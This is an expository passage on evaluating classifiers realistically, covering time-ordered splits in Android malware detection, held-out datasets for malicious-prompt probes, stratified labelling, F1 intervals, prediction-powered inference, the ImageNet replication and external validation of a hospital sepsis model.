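Research on Android malware has a well-documented case of a misleading split. Published F1 scores had reached 0.99 when Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, traced much of that success to unrealistic test data. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in an extended version with the same title, repeated the work on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malware. They tested two detectors that use the same features, such as the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls. Drebin is a linear classifier, and DeepDrebin is a neural network.

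A realistic test, they argue, has to meet three constraints.

1. Every training app is older than every test app.
2. Within each test period, the malicious and the benign apps come from the same months. Otherwise a classifier may tell them apart by age, for example by whether an app uses a recently introduced system function.
3. The share of malware in the test set matches the share in actual use. Estimates for Android ranged from 6% to 16%, and Kan and colleagues settled on 10%.

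The table shows F1 scores with the same share of malware in the training and test sets.

| Split | Share of malware | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random folds | 90% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Random folds | 10% | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Train on 2014, test on later years | 90% | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Train on 2014, test on later years | 10% | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Both the class mix and the passage of time lower the scores, but how much each contributes depends on which we correct first. Drebin's score falls by 0.13 when we correct the class mix and by another 0.38 when we then correct the time order. In the reverse order, it falls by 0.18 for time and then by 0.33 for the class mix. DeepDrebin's score falls by 0.14 with the first correction and by another 0.48 with the second, whichever we correct first.

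The effects interact partly because F1 depends on prevalence. At 90% malware, false alarms hardly affect F1, and a detector that flagged every app would score 0.95. The time-ordered scores of 0.80 and 0.84 are below that. At 10% malware, flagging every app would score only 0.18, so the detectors that scored 0.47 and 0.36 have some ability to detect malware, though their scores are low. The training mix also matters, because training on 90% malware makes Drebin flag apps more readily, which lowers its time-ordered F1 at a realistic 10% from 0.47 to 0.39.

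Random folds inflate the scores because malware comes in families of closely related programs. A random split is likely to put at least one member of every family into the training set, but a detector in use also has to classify programs from families that didn't exist when its developers trained it.

An unrealistic split can also make a detector look worse. When Kan and colleagues broke the second constraint by taking benign and malicious apps from different years, Drebin's F1 at 10% malware was 0.30, compared with 0.47 under a realistic split. In the 2018 paper, the same mistake had raised its F1 from 0.58 to 0.77. An evaluator therefore can't correct for a bad split by subtracting a standard amount.

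### How often the model will be retrained

A time-ordered test must also cover the right length of time. Kan and colleagues compute F1 separately for each test month and summarise the results as the area under time (AUT). For monthly scores F₁ to F_N, AUT is the average of (Fₖ + Fₖ₊₁) / 2 over all pairs of neighbouring months. For example, scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 give an AUT of (0.7 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.6.

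Without retraining, Drebin's AUT over 48 months is 0.50 and DeepDrebin's is 0.49. Drebin's fell from 0.75 over the first three months to 0.14 over the last three. When Kan and colleagues retrained the detectors every month on all the apps seen so far, AUT rose to 0.79 for Drebin and 0.82 for DeepDrebin, not far below the random-fold scores. A company that retrains its detector monthly should also retrain it monthly during testing.

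The retraining result depends on labelling all 201,490 new apps. Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label about 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate, the job would take almost seven years. Labelling only the 1% of each month's apps with the least certain predictions took 1,993 labels and gave AUTs of 0.63 and 0.65.

Even the realistic scores may be somewhat too high. Kan and colleagues took their labels from antivirus programs and left out the roughly 9% of apps that only one to three programs had flagged. Those apps are presumably among the hardest to classify.

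### What later malware studies found

Both detectors are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but other researchers have adopted the rules. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a malware competition with four successive test rounds, nine benign apps for every malicious one, and a ranking by AUT.

Newer collections of Android apps show the same decline over longer periods. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) trained four standard classifiers on apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on about a decade of later apps.

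| Test apps | F1 | Share of malware missed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out months of 2013 and 2014 | 0.95–0.97 | 2–5% | 3–4% |
| 2016 and 2017 | 0.53–0.59 | 51–56% | 2–5% |
| 2018 to 2025 | 0.42–0.48 | 64–70% | 1–2% |

Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and benign apps but couldn't find enough malware for some years, so part of the decline in F1 might come from a changing class mix. As a rough check, we can hold malware at 10% and recalculate F1 from the average error rates of LightGBM, their best classifier in the same-period test. This gives about 0.88 for the same-period test, then 0.60 and 0.49 for newer apps. The reported same-period score was therefore too high for a realistic class mix, but the changing mix doesn't explain most of the decline. The classifiers rarely raised false alarms on newer apps but no longer recognised most of the malware.

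Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, examined 858,859 apps and found F1 scores of around 0.90 when the test apps came from the same period as the training apps, 0.40 on somewhat later apps (with a wide standard deviation of about 0.3) and 0.30 on much later ones. Combining several kinds of information about each app, such as the permissions it requests, its behaviour when run and the calls between its functions, raised the best score on the latest apps from 0.36 to 0.48. However, Kamol and colleagues picked the best combination separately for each test period, so the gain is probably smaller in practice. The Android studies draw on the same public archive of apps, and several of the same researchers worked on both of these collections, so the studies do not independently confirm each other.

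Detectors that don't learn from old apps seem to lose less accuracy over time. In *Moirae* (2026), the accuracy of one conventional detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92% on apps from 2017 to 62% on apps from 2021. A system of AI agents that examines each app without such training stayed between about 87% and 92%. But its language models were probably trained on text written after 2021, which could include descriptions of the malware in the test. If so, the comparison breaks the first constraint.

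Drift is much milder for some other file types. Kan and colleagues measured an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months for Windows programs and 0.97 over ten weeks for PDF files, although ten weeks may be too short for much to change. In *AsmRAG* (2026), a standard Windows classifier's F1 fell only from 0.948 on programs from mid-2023 to 0.905 on those from the second half of 2024. The Android decline is therefore a poor guide to how much scores will fall in other fields, or even for other malware.

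### Holding out a whole dataset

The probes for malicious prompts described earlier failed on datasets that other people had built. *When Benchmarks Lie* runs this kind of test systematically. It combines 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and merges two datasets that are nearly identical. It then leaves out each dataset in turn, trains a probe on the others and tests it on the one left out.

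The ROC-AUC was 0.996 with five-fold cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out. The gap was between 8 and 16.5 percentage points for all four language models tested. Six of the datasets have official test sets, so accuracy on them can be compared directly.

| Dataset | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with the dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
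| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset. The gap for deepset could be due to chance because its test set has only 116 prompts, but the four largest gaps are far too big to be due to chance.

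One likely reason for the gap is that the datasets are easy to tell apart. A classifier trained to identify which dataset a prompt came from was right 96.6% of the time. Of the 17 datasets left after the merger, 11 contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so anything that identifies one of them also reveals the label. This can't fully explain the gap, because five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt had an average gap of 12.5 points.

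The experiments don't prove that shortcuts cause the gap, though shortcuts are the most obvious explanation. Switching off 14 features that looked like shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, perhaps because other features carried the same information. Seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the training data, also failed to close the gap. Part of the gap in AUC may come from the calculation, which pools scores from 17 separately trained classifiers. If one classifier generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled ranking gets worse even when each ranks its own prompts well.

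### When the test is outside everything in the collection

The drop was even larger in a safety task at PAN 2026, a series of text analysis competitions, where participants had to decide whether an AI model's written reasoning about a query was safe or unsafe. In *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, Condrey (2026) reports that a fine-tuned multilingual language model's macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) fell from 0.834 in validation to 0.448 on the official test. Tossing a coin scores about 0.5 when the classes are equally common.

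The training texts were 8,000 to 12,000 characters long and all in one language, while the test texts averaged 424 characters and were in more than 15 languages. A random validation split could not reproduce this difference, and no other split could have reproduced it fully, because the training data had no short texts in other languages. Holding out a group can only test for differences between groups already in the data.

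| System | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.834 | 0.448 |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 0.793 | 0.500 |
| Rule that looks for refusals | 0.624 | 0.350 |
| Classifier based on 28 text features | 0.502 | 0.362 |

Condrey writes that the model with the best validation score had the worst test score, but two systems in the table did worse on the test. Validation scores still separated the better pair of systems from the worse pair, although they put the best two in the wrong order. Condrey eventually reached 0.66 with a system that uses a language model to judge whether the query is harmful and searches the reasoning for a refusal in any of 22 languages. The winning team scored 0.75.

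### Where a random split is good enough

These examples come from fields where large gaps are common or where researchers looked for them. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) balances them with experiments on 2,047 public tabular datasets, each with two classes.

Most of Roth's experiments use random cross-validation, so they can't test whether it is adequate. The evidence on that question comes from 129 datasets with columns that seemed to record time, where Roth compared random splits with training on earlier rows and testing on later ones. Time-ordered splits have less training data in the early rounds, which lowers scores for a reason unrelated to time, so he gave the random splits the same training sizes.

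| Datasets | Number | Average amount by which the random split overstated AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine timestamps | 14 | 0.023 |
| Columns that only looked like dates | 23 | 0.002 |
| Currency prices, as a control | 92 | −0.006 |

Roth concludes that random cross-validation is adequate for typical tabular datasets without time structure. For datasets with time structure, the average effect of 0.023 is small but uncertain. The effect was positive in only 8 of the 14 datasets. One of the 14, on credit card fraud, showed an effect of 0.12 in a sample of 20,000 rows but 0.013 in the full data. If the average used the larger figure, this dataset contributed more than a third of it.

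The AUC of Haque and colleagues' classifiers fell by 0.17 to 0.26 between the same-period test and the test on apps from 2016 and 2017, about ten times Roth's average. A larger effect is to be expected because malware authors try to evade detectors and the gap between training and test was years long. Together, the results suggest that an evaluator should account for time order if the data have real dates, especially if people have a reason to change their behaviour in response to the model.

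There is much less evidence on splitting by group. Roth tested only one dataset with a usable group column. It covered clicks on advertisements, and the random split overstated AUC by 0.01. Most public datasets no longer include patient or customer IDs, so the experiment couldn't cover the cases where grouping should matter most.

Roth also found that misusing the test set can do more harm than choosing the wrong split. Trying ten model configurations on the test set and reporting the best one raised AUC by 0.040 on average. Picking the best of ten random seeds raised it by 0.045, though this effect almost disappeared with 5,000 or more cases. Computing each feature's average and spread on all the data before splitting, a mistake that textbooks warn about, made almost no difference. Whatever the split, the evaluator should choose the model, its settings and its threshold without looking at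 the test set.

### When holding out a source is too pessimistic

Leaving a whole source out of training and testing on it gives a fair score for new sources, but the score is usually too low for sources the model was trained on. If a hospital contributed training data and will use the model on its own future patients, it should hold out only its later patients for the test rather than all of its data.

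Many models will be used on cases from both familiar and new sources. If a share w of cases comes from familiar sources, the overall accuracy is w × (accuracy on familiar sources) + (1 − w) × (accuracy on new sources). For a filter that gets 95% of messages right in familiar offices and 80% in new ones, with 90% of the mail going to familiar offices, this gives 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.935. F1 scores don't average this way, so the evaluator has to combine the shares of true positives, false positives and false negatives with the same weights, then compute F1 from the totals.

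Holding out one source can underestimate performance even on new sources. With only three hospitals in the collection, leaving one out removes about a third of the training data that the final model will have. The source left out may also be more unusual than any in the target population, or need a different threshold that its users would quickly set. *When Benchmarks Lie* notes that holding out a dataset can also understate the drop in real use if the datasets in the collection were all built by similar methods.

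With few sources, the average is also very uncertain. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, accuracy on the dataset left out ranged from 43% to nearly 100%, with an average of 81%. If we treat the 17 datasets as a random sample of possible ones, that average has a margin of error of about eight points, despite the 105,000 prompts. The result for a particular new dataset is even harder to predict. Classifiers built on one language model caught 99% of the attacks in a dataset called InjecAgent, while those built on another caught none.

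### Reading the gap between two or three splits

An evaluator who isn't sure which differences matter can split the same data in several ways and compare the scores. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) does this for models that predict which lines of a program its developers will soon remove. It measures concordance, the share of pairs of lines that the model ranks in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5.

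| Split | Concordance |
|---|---|
| By file | 0.83 |
| By directory, or by the commit that added the lines | about 0.75 |
| By time | 0.72 |
| By project | lowest |

The sharp drop in score from the split by file to the split by commit suggests why the scores were inflated. Developers often add lines to several files in one commit and later remove them together, so a split by file puts some of these lines in the training set and others in the test set. Most of the inflation had little to do with time. The split by project gives the lowest score, but it tests how well the model works on projects it has never seen, so it is the wrong test for a tool that will learn from a project's own history.

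For a comparison like this to be informative, only the split should change.

1. Use the same kind of model, the same measure and the same way of choosing the threshold throughout.
2. Run a random split and one or two splits that hold out what will be new in use.
3. Give every split the same amount of training data, and weight the test cases to the target's class mix.
4. Repeat each split with several draws, or with several cut-off dates, and compare the gap with the variation between repeats.

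The last step matters because a single result can be far off. Gurov's time-ordered concordance ranged from 0.55 to 0.72 depending on the cut-off date. The usual margin of error for cross-validation is also too narrow. Roth found that nominal 95% intervals contained the score from a large held-out sample only 55% of the time. This rose to about 87% when he set the margin to 1.96 times the standard deviation of the fold scores, without dividing by the square root of the number of folds. With five folds and a standard deviation of 0.03, this change widens the margin from 0.026 to 0.059.

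A small gap can mean that the model generalizes well to new groups, or that the groups are too similar to make the test hard. Training a classifier to tell the groups apart, as described earlier for the sample and the target, helps to show which explanation is right. If the classifier can't do better than guessing, holding out a group adds little to a random split.

Suppose the firm's filter has an F1 of 0.59 with a random split, 0.57 with whole mailboxes held out and 0.45 with the latest three months held out. Repeated runs vary by about 0.03. The filter should then work roughly as well for new employees as for existing ones, but it performs worse on new spam. If the firm doesn't plan to retrain the filter, it should forecast an F1 of 0.45 for the next three months. It should also spend its labelling budget on recent mail before adding more mailboxes.

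## Measuring accuracy and F1 on a labelled sample from the target population

All the tests so far reuse labels the firm already has. Once it can collect mail from the office where the filter will run, it can label some of those messages and compute the scores directly, without assuming that recall or the false positive rate carries over. The quality of the result depends on how the firm picks the messages, how carefully its staff label them, and how many turn out to be spam.

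### Simple random samples and rare classes

In a simple random sample, every case in the target population has the same chance of selection. The evaluator lists all the cases from the stated period, for example from the mail server's log, and picks from them with a random number generator. Accuracy, recall, precision and F1 on the chosen cases then estimate the population's values without weights. Messages that staff happen to forward cannot replace this sample because, as Meng's formula showed, even a slight preference for easy cases can make thousands of labels no more informative than a few dozen random ones.

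A sample of 2,000 is usually enough to estimate accuracy, but estimating recall takes far more labels, because only the positive cases count towards it. At 1% prevalence, 2,000 random cases contain about 20 positives. If the model finds 16 of them, its recall is 0.80, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.92. Narrowing the interval to five points either side would take about 250 positives, and so about 25,000 labels.

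*Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) describes the same problem for training data. People usually get around it by searching for keywords, which finds positives with little effort but over-represents some kinds. For example, news articles about contraception that use the term "birth control" lean heavily towards Catholic perspectives, even though the term looks precise. Keyword search does even more damage in a test sample, because a message that matches no keyword has no chance of selection and no weight can make up for its absence. If the model relies on the same words as the search, its recall will also look too high.

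An unbiased estimate requires every case to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. The chances don't have to be equal, which allows cheaper designs.

### Labelling flagged and unflagged cases at different rates

The evaluator can use the model's output to decide how to sample cases for labelling. If the model flags 2,000 of 100,000 cases, the evaluator draws one random sample from the flagged cases and another from the rest, then weights each label by the number of cases it represents.

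| | Cases | Labelled | Positives found | Weight of each label | Estimated positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 400 | 200 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 98,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 98 | 490 |

The estimates are therefore 1,000 true positives, 1,000 false positives and 490 false negatives. Recall is 1,000 / 1,490 = 0.67, precision is 0.50 and F1 is 2,000 / 3,490 = 0.57. Without the weights, recall would be 200 / 205 = 0.98 and F1 would be 400 / 605 = 0.66. Precision is the same either way because it uses only flagged cases.

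This design measures precision much better than a simple random sample of the same size. With 400 flagged cases, the 95% interval for precision is 0.45 to 0.55. A random sample of 1,400 would contain only about 28 flagged cases, and the interval would be about 0.33 to 0.67.

It hardly improves the estimate of recall, however, because the figure of 490 missed positives is based on five cases. The interval for five in 1,000 is about 0.2% to 1.2%, or 210 to 1,140 missed positives. Even if precision were exactly 0.50, recall could be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.83 and F1 from 0.48 to 0.62. A simple random sample of 1,400 would give about the same interval for recall.

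To estimate recall more precisely, the evaluator can split the unflagged cases by the model's score, since most missed positives probably fall just short of the threshold. Suppose that 8,000 of the unflagged cases have middling scores and contain 450 missed positives, while the other 90,000 have low scores and contain 40. Labelling 500 cases from each group, instead of 1,000 from the whole, would cut the standard error of the estimated number missed from about 220 to about 120. An evaluator who doesn't know those figures in advance gains less, because the 500 low-scoring cases would most likely contain no positives, and that result is still consistent with a rate of up to 0.6%, or about 540 missed cases in the group. The evaluator can rule this out only by labelling more low-scoring cases.

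The large weights also magnify labelling mistakes. If labellers wrongly mark 1% of legitimate messages as spam, the 1,000 unflagged messages will include about ten mislabelled as spam, in addition to the five that really are spam. The estimate of missed spam then triples, and estimated recall falls from 0.67 to about 0.4. A second person should therefore check every message labelled as spam, in both groups, without knowing which ones the filter flagged. If the two disagree, a third can decide, since discarding disputed messages would favour easy cases.

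### Intervals for F1

F1 isn't a simple proportion, but Lam and colleagues use a related measure that is. F\* is the share of true positives among all cases that are positive, flagged or both:

F\* = TP / (TP + FP + FN), and F1 = 2F\* / (1 + F\*)

F1 always rises with F\*, so an evaluator can compute an interval for F\* with any standard method for proportions and convert both ends to F1. Suppose the 16 true positives from the random sample came with 24 false positives and 4 false negatives. F\* is then 16 / (16 + 24 + 4) = 0.36, and the Wilson method, a standard choice for small samples, gives an interval of 0.24 to 0.51. Converting these values gives an F1 of 0.53 with an interval of 0.38 to 0.68.

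A common alternative, the Wald method, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, where the squared standard error is F1(1 − F1)(2 − F1)² / (2 × (TP + FP + FN)). It gives nearly the same interval in the example but is unreliable for high scores. With 19 true positives and one error, its upper limit is 1.02, although F1 cannot exceed 1. With 20 true positives and no errors, it gives an interval of zero width at 1, while the Wilson method gives 0.91 to 1. In simulations by Lam and colleagues, Wilson intervals also contained the true F1 at closer to the intended rate.

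These formulas assume a simple random sample. For a stratified sample, the evaluator can bootstrap an interval by drawing new samples with replacement from the labelled cases within each group, recalculating the weighted F1 each time, and taking the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If the labelled cases from the unflagged group include no positives, the new samples won't include any from that group either, and recall will be exactly 1 in every one. An exact interval for the rate of missed positives is safer in that case.

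Even when its interval is narrow, F1 may not reveal that a classifier misses much of one part of the positive class. Silcock and Löwe trained classifiers to find hate speech against religious groups, starting with examples that all targeted Muslims, and compared nine ways of choosing further comments to label. Of the 110 hateful comments in the test set, 63 targeted other religions. The classifier found 2% of these with one method and 55% with another. The F1 of the classifier that found 55% was not significantly different from the best of the nine, so choosing by F1 alone could have meant passing over a classifier with far better coverage. Evaluators should therefore report recall for each important subgroup, with its own interval.

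### Prediction-powered inference

An evaluator usually has far more unlabelled cases than labelled ones. Prediction-powered inference uses them to make an estimate more precise, with the help of a model that predicts the missing labels. The estimate combines three numbers:

estimate = L + w × (P_all − P_lab)

L is the usual estimate from the true labels. P_lab is the same estimate with predicted labels in place of the true ones, and P_all is the estimate from predicted labels on all cases, labelled and unlabelled. The weight w controls how much the predictions count.

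Suppose the firm wants to know the share of spam. In 1,000 labelled messages, 11% are spam. A language model marks 14% of the same messages as spam (P_lab), but only 12% of all 100,000 (P_all). With w = 1, the estimate is 11% + (12% − 14%) = 9%. The labelled sample happened to contain too many messages that look like spam, so the correction lowers the estimate. The model also overestimates the share of spam, but this error affects both P_lab and P_all, so it cancels out on average.

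The gain depends on how well the predictions track the labels. Each case contributes one value to the estimate with its true label and another with its predicted label. Let r be the correlation between these two values across cases. If only a small fraction of cases have labels, the best choice of w multiplies the variance by about 1 − r². A correlation of 0.8 therefore reduces the variance as much as having nearly three times as many labels, and a correlation of 0.5 as much as having about a third more. If the predictions are useless, the best w is close to zero and the estimate is close to the one from the labels alone.

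Earlier versions of the method mainly covered quantities such as averages and regression coefficients. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, extend it to recall, the false positive rate and ROC-AUC. They also allow for covariate shift between the labelled and unlabelled cases. Let π(x) be the chance that a case with input x has a label. To estimate a score for all the cases together, the evaluator weights each labelled case by 1 / π(x) in both L and P_lab. To estimate it for the unlabelled population only, the evaluator weights each labelled case by (1 − π(x)) / π(x) instead, and every case in P_all by 1 − π(x). This suits a firm with an old labelled collection and new unlabelled mail. If 80% of the messages of some kind in the pooled data come from the old collection, each labelled one gets a weight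 of 0.25, compared with 4 if only 20% do.

Zou and colleagues demonstrate the first version on 6,497 Portuguese wines by measuring how well density distinguishes red wines from white. They trained the helper model on 2,000 of the wines. Each of the others had a 20% or 30% chance of keeping its label, depending on its quality rating, and they hid the rest of the labels.

| Measure | Labels only (standard error) | With predictions (standard error) | If every wine had a label |
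|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.214 (0.026) | 0.204 (0.012) | 0.202 |
| False positive rate | 0.097 (0.011) | 0.110 (0.005) | 0.111 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.790 (0.015) | 0.772 (0.008) | 0.775 |

The standard errors fell by about half, which would otherwise have required about four times as many labels. But the helper model had a ROC-AUC of 0.996, and a quarter of the wines were red. An evaluator who had such a good helper for the target population could use it as the classifier, so gains in practice will usually be smaller.

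The helper can be the model under evaluation. This works for recall and the false positive rate, partly because the method uses the share of the whole population that the model flags. It doesn't improve the estimate of accuracy if the helper's predictions are the model's own yes-or-no answers, because these always agree with themselves, so P_all and P_lab both equal 1. Zou and colleagues don't work out F1, but their general result should cover it because F1, like recall, is a smooth function of averages.

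The method requires the chance of getting a label to depend only on the inputs, which rules out spam reports from staff, and to lie strictly between zero and one for every kind of case, which rules out keyword searches. If nobody designed the sampling, the evaluator has to estimate this chance, π(x), and a poor estimate biases the result. The guarantee that using predictions never makes the result less precise applies only to large samples, and twenty positives are probably too few to rely on it.

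### The rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets

Even a careful attempt to draw new cases from the same source can produce a different population. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new images from the larger collection that the originals came from, matched the keywords within each class, and had two graduate students label them. For ImageNet, they collected photographs uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals. At least ten online workers judged whether each photograph showed the object, and the share who said yes is the photograph's selection frequency. The researchers chose 10,000 photographs whose selection frequencies matched those of the original images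 in each class.

Recht et al. (2019) tested models from about a decade of research on new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower than on the original test set for CIFAR-10, and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

| Test | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Rank, original and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 and 1 |
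| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 and 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 and 31 |
| ImageNet | best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 and 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 and 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 and 64 |

Chance can't explain the drops, since the new accuracies have margins of error of only about one or two points. Researchers had tuned their models on the same test images for years, but overfitting to those images should have made gains on them shrink on the new ones. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old test came with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. Accuracy on the old tests was therefore still a good guide to which model was better, but a poor guide to how accurate it would be on new images. Recht and colleagues couldn't rule out overfitting that lowers every model's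 new accuracy by the same amount.

They suspected that small differences in how people had chosen the images caused the drop in accuracy. To test this for ImageNet, they built two more test sets from the same pool of photographs. The first used only images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and the second used the ten most frequently selected images in each class. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 3.2 points lower on the first set, 2.1 points higher on the second, and 11.8 points lower on the matched set. The highest and lowest of these averages were about 14 points apart, although all three sets contained correctly labelled photographs of the same classes from the same source.

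*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a flaw in the matching. With about ten workers per image, a selection frequency is a noisy measurement. Suppose that 80% of all workers would select each original image, and that the same is true of a fifth of the candidates from Flickr, but that only 50% would select each of the other candidates. Among candidates that exactly eight out of ten workers select, about 37% are from the 50% group, so the true average is about 69%, not 80%. Matching on the noisy measurement therefore produces a new test set whose images are, on average, harder to recognise than the originals.

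Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching on the earlier data with five workers per image instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as their explanation predicts.

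They then estimated what the gap would have been if the true selection frequencies had matched. Reweighting the images by the new measurements reduced it from 11.7 points to 5.7. The new measurements are also noisy, and a statistical model of the remaining noise reduced the gap to 3.6 points, with a margin of error of 1.5. An extra point on the old test now came with about one extra point on the new test, so better models no longer had an advantage.

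The remaining 3.6 points could come from several sources. Some workers select more images than others, which the correction doesn't account for. The original images had also passed two rounds of human judgment, years apart, while the new ones had passed only one. Overfitting and a real difference between the two sets of photographs are also possible, and Engstrom and colleagues couldn't separate them.

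The models still got the new images wrong more often, but the correction shows that most of the drop came from the images being harder, not from the models doing worse on equally hard ones. The safest course for an evaluator is to keep every case drawn at random from the target population, because filtering or matching cases by a noisy rating can change their difficulty without anyone noticing.

### Two versions of a sepsis model in hospitals

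In medicine, external validation means testing a model on patients from places other than where its developers built it. A well-known case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff about patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a maker of hospital records software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a 2021 external validation by Wong and others found a ROC-AUC of 0.63, a recall of 33% and a precision of 12%, all of which implied lower accuracy than earlier reports. That recall and precision give an F1 score of 0.18. Results varied widely between studies, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of ROC-AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

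Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems after each had adjusted and deployed it. They set the threshold at each site to give a recall of 0.60. The F1 scores below are calculated from that recall and the published precision.

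| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| ROC-AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| False positive rate | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Precision | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| F1 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Epic had reported ROC-AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests at three sites. The new version scored slightly below that range at one of the four health systems and above it at two. The old version, run on the same visits, had ROC-AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and a precision of 0.07 to 0.14.

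MetroHealth had the highest ROC-AUC but a lower F1 than Oregon or Emory, because sepsis was rarest at MetroHealth. If 5% of visits at every site involved sepsis and the error rates stayed the same, F1 would be about 0.25 in Michigan, 0.31 in Oregon, 0.44 at Emory and 0.51 at MetroHealth, which is the same order as the ROC-AUCs.

The choice of unit affects the results even more. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and the table counts a visit as flagged if any score before the onset of sepsis passed the threshold. When Wong and colleagues evaluated each score separately, by whether sepsis followed within four hours, precision fell to between 0.02 and 0.04. Staff would have to check 24 to 69 alerts to find one such case.

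The recall of 0.60 also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour for patients without a blood count, and excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that hour. This removed between 10% and 30% of the sepsis cases, depending on the site. If we count them as missed, recall in Michigan falls from 0.60 to 0.42.

Alerts from the new version may also have influenced the labels. The study's definition of sepsis requires, among other things, that a doctor ordered a culture and antibiotics, and an alert could prompt both. The old version ran silently, so any such effect would favour the new one. But sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years, which suggests the effect was not large.

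The thresholds that gave a recall of 0.60 ranged from 14 to 37 on the model's 100-point scale. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get a very different recall, so it needs a labelled sample of its own patients to choose its own threshold.

### Explaining a gap between reported and measured scores

When the measured score is lower than the reported one, the evaluator will want to know why, because different causes have different remedies. Suppose a firm's spam filter had an accuracy of 0.89 and an F1 of 0.59 on the old test set, but scores 0.77 and 0.23 on 1,000 random messages from a branch office. Spam makes up 5% of that office's mail, compared with 10% of the test set. The office also gets more subtle spam and more newsletters. To separate the effects of these differences, the firm can change one at a time.

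1. Weight the old test set so that 5% of it is spam.
2. Within spam and within legitimate mail, weight the messages to match the office's mix of types, which the labelled sample shows.
3. Compare the result with the score measured at the office.

| | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Old test set | 0.890 | 0.59 |
| Weighted to the office's share of spam | 0.895 | 0.43 |
| Also weighted to its mix of message types | 0.819 | 0.28 |
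| Measured at the office | 0.774 | 0.23 |

The smaller share of spam lowers F1 by 0.16 but hardly affects accuracy. The mix of types lowers both. The remaining 4.5-point drop in accuracy has a margin of error of about four points, so chance could account for most of it. If the remaining drop is real, either the office labels similar messages differently, or its mail includes kinds of messages that the old test set lacks, which weighting that set can't correct for.

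Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, separate these two explanations by comparing the populations only where they overlap. They define a shared population in which an input is common only if it is common in both the old population and the target. If p(x) and q(x) are its frequencies in the two, its frequency in the shared population is proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). The increase in the error rate then splits into three parts:

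- the old error rate on the shared inputs minus the old error rate on the old inputs, which is large if the target has more of the familiar cases that the model finds hard
- the target's error rate minus the old error rate, both on the shared inputs, which is large if the relation between input and label has changed
- the target's error rate on all its inputs minus its error rate on the shared ones, which is large if the model does badly on cases that were rare or absent in the old data

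To estimate the parts, the evaluator needs labelled cases from both populations and a classifier that tells the populations apart, as in the earlier comparison of sample and target. With equal numbers from each, every old case is weighted by the predicted probability that it came from the target, and every target case by the predicted probability that it came from the old population. For the filter trained only on short messages, the shared population contains only short messages, and both error rates on them are zero. The third part therefore accounts for the whole drop of 25 points, which is correct because the drop comes from the long messages missing from training.

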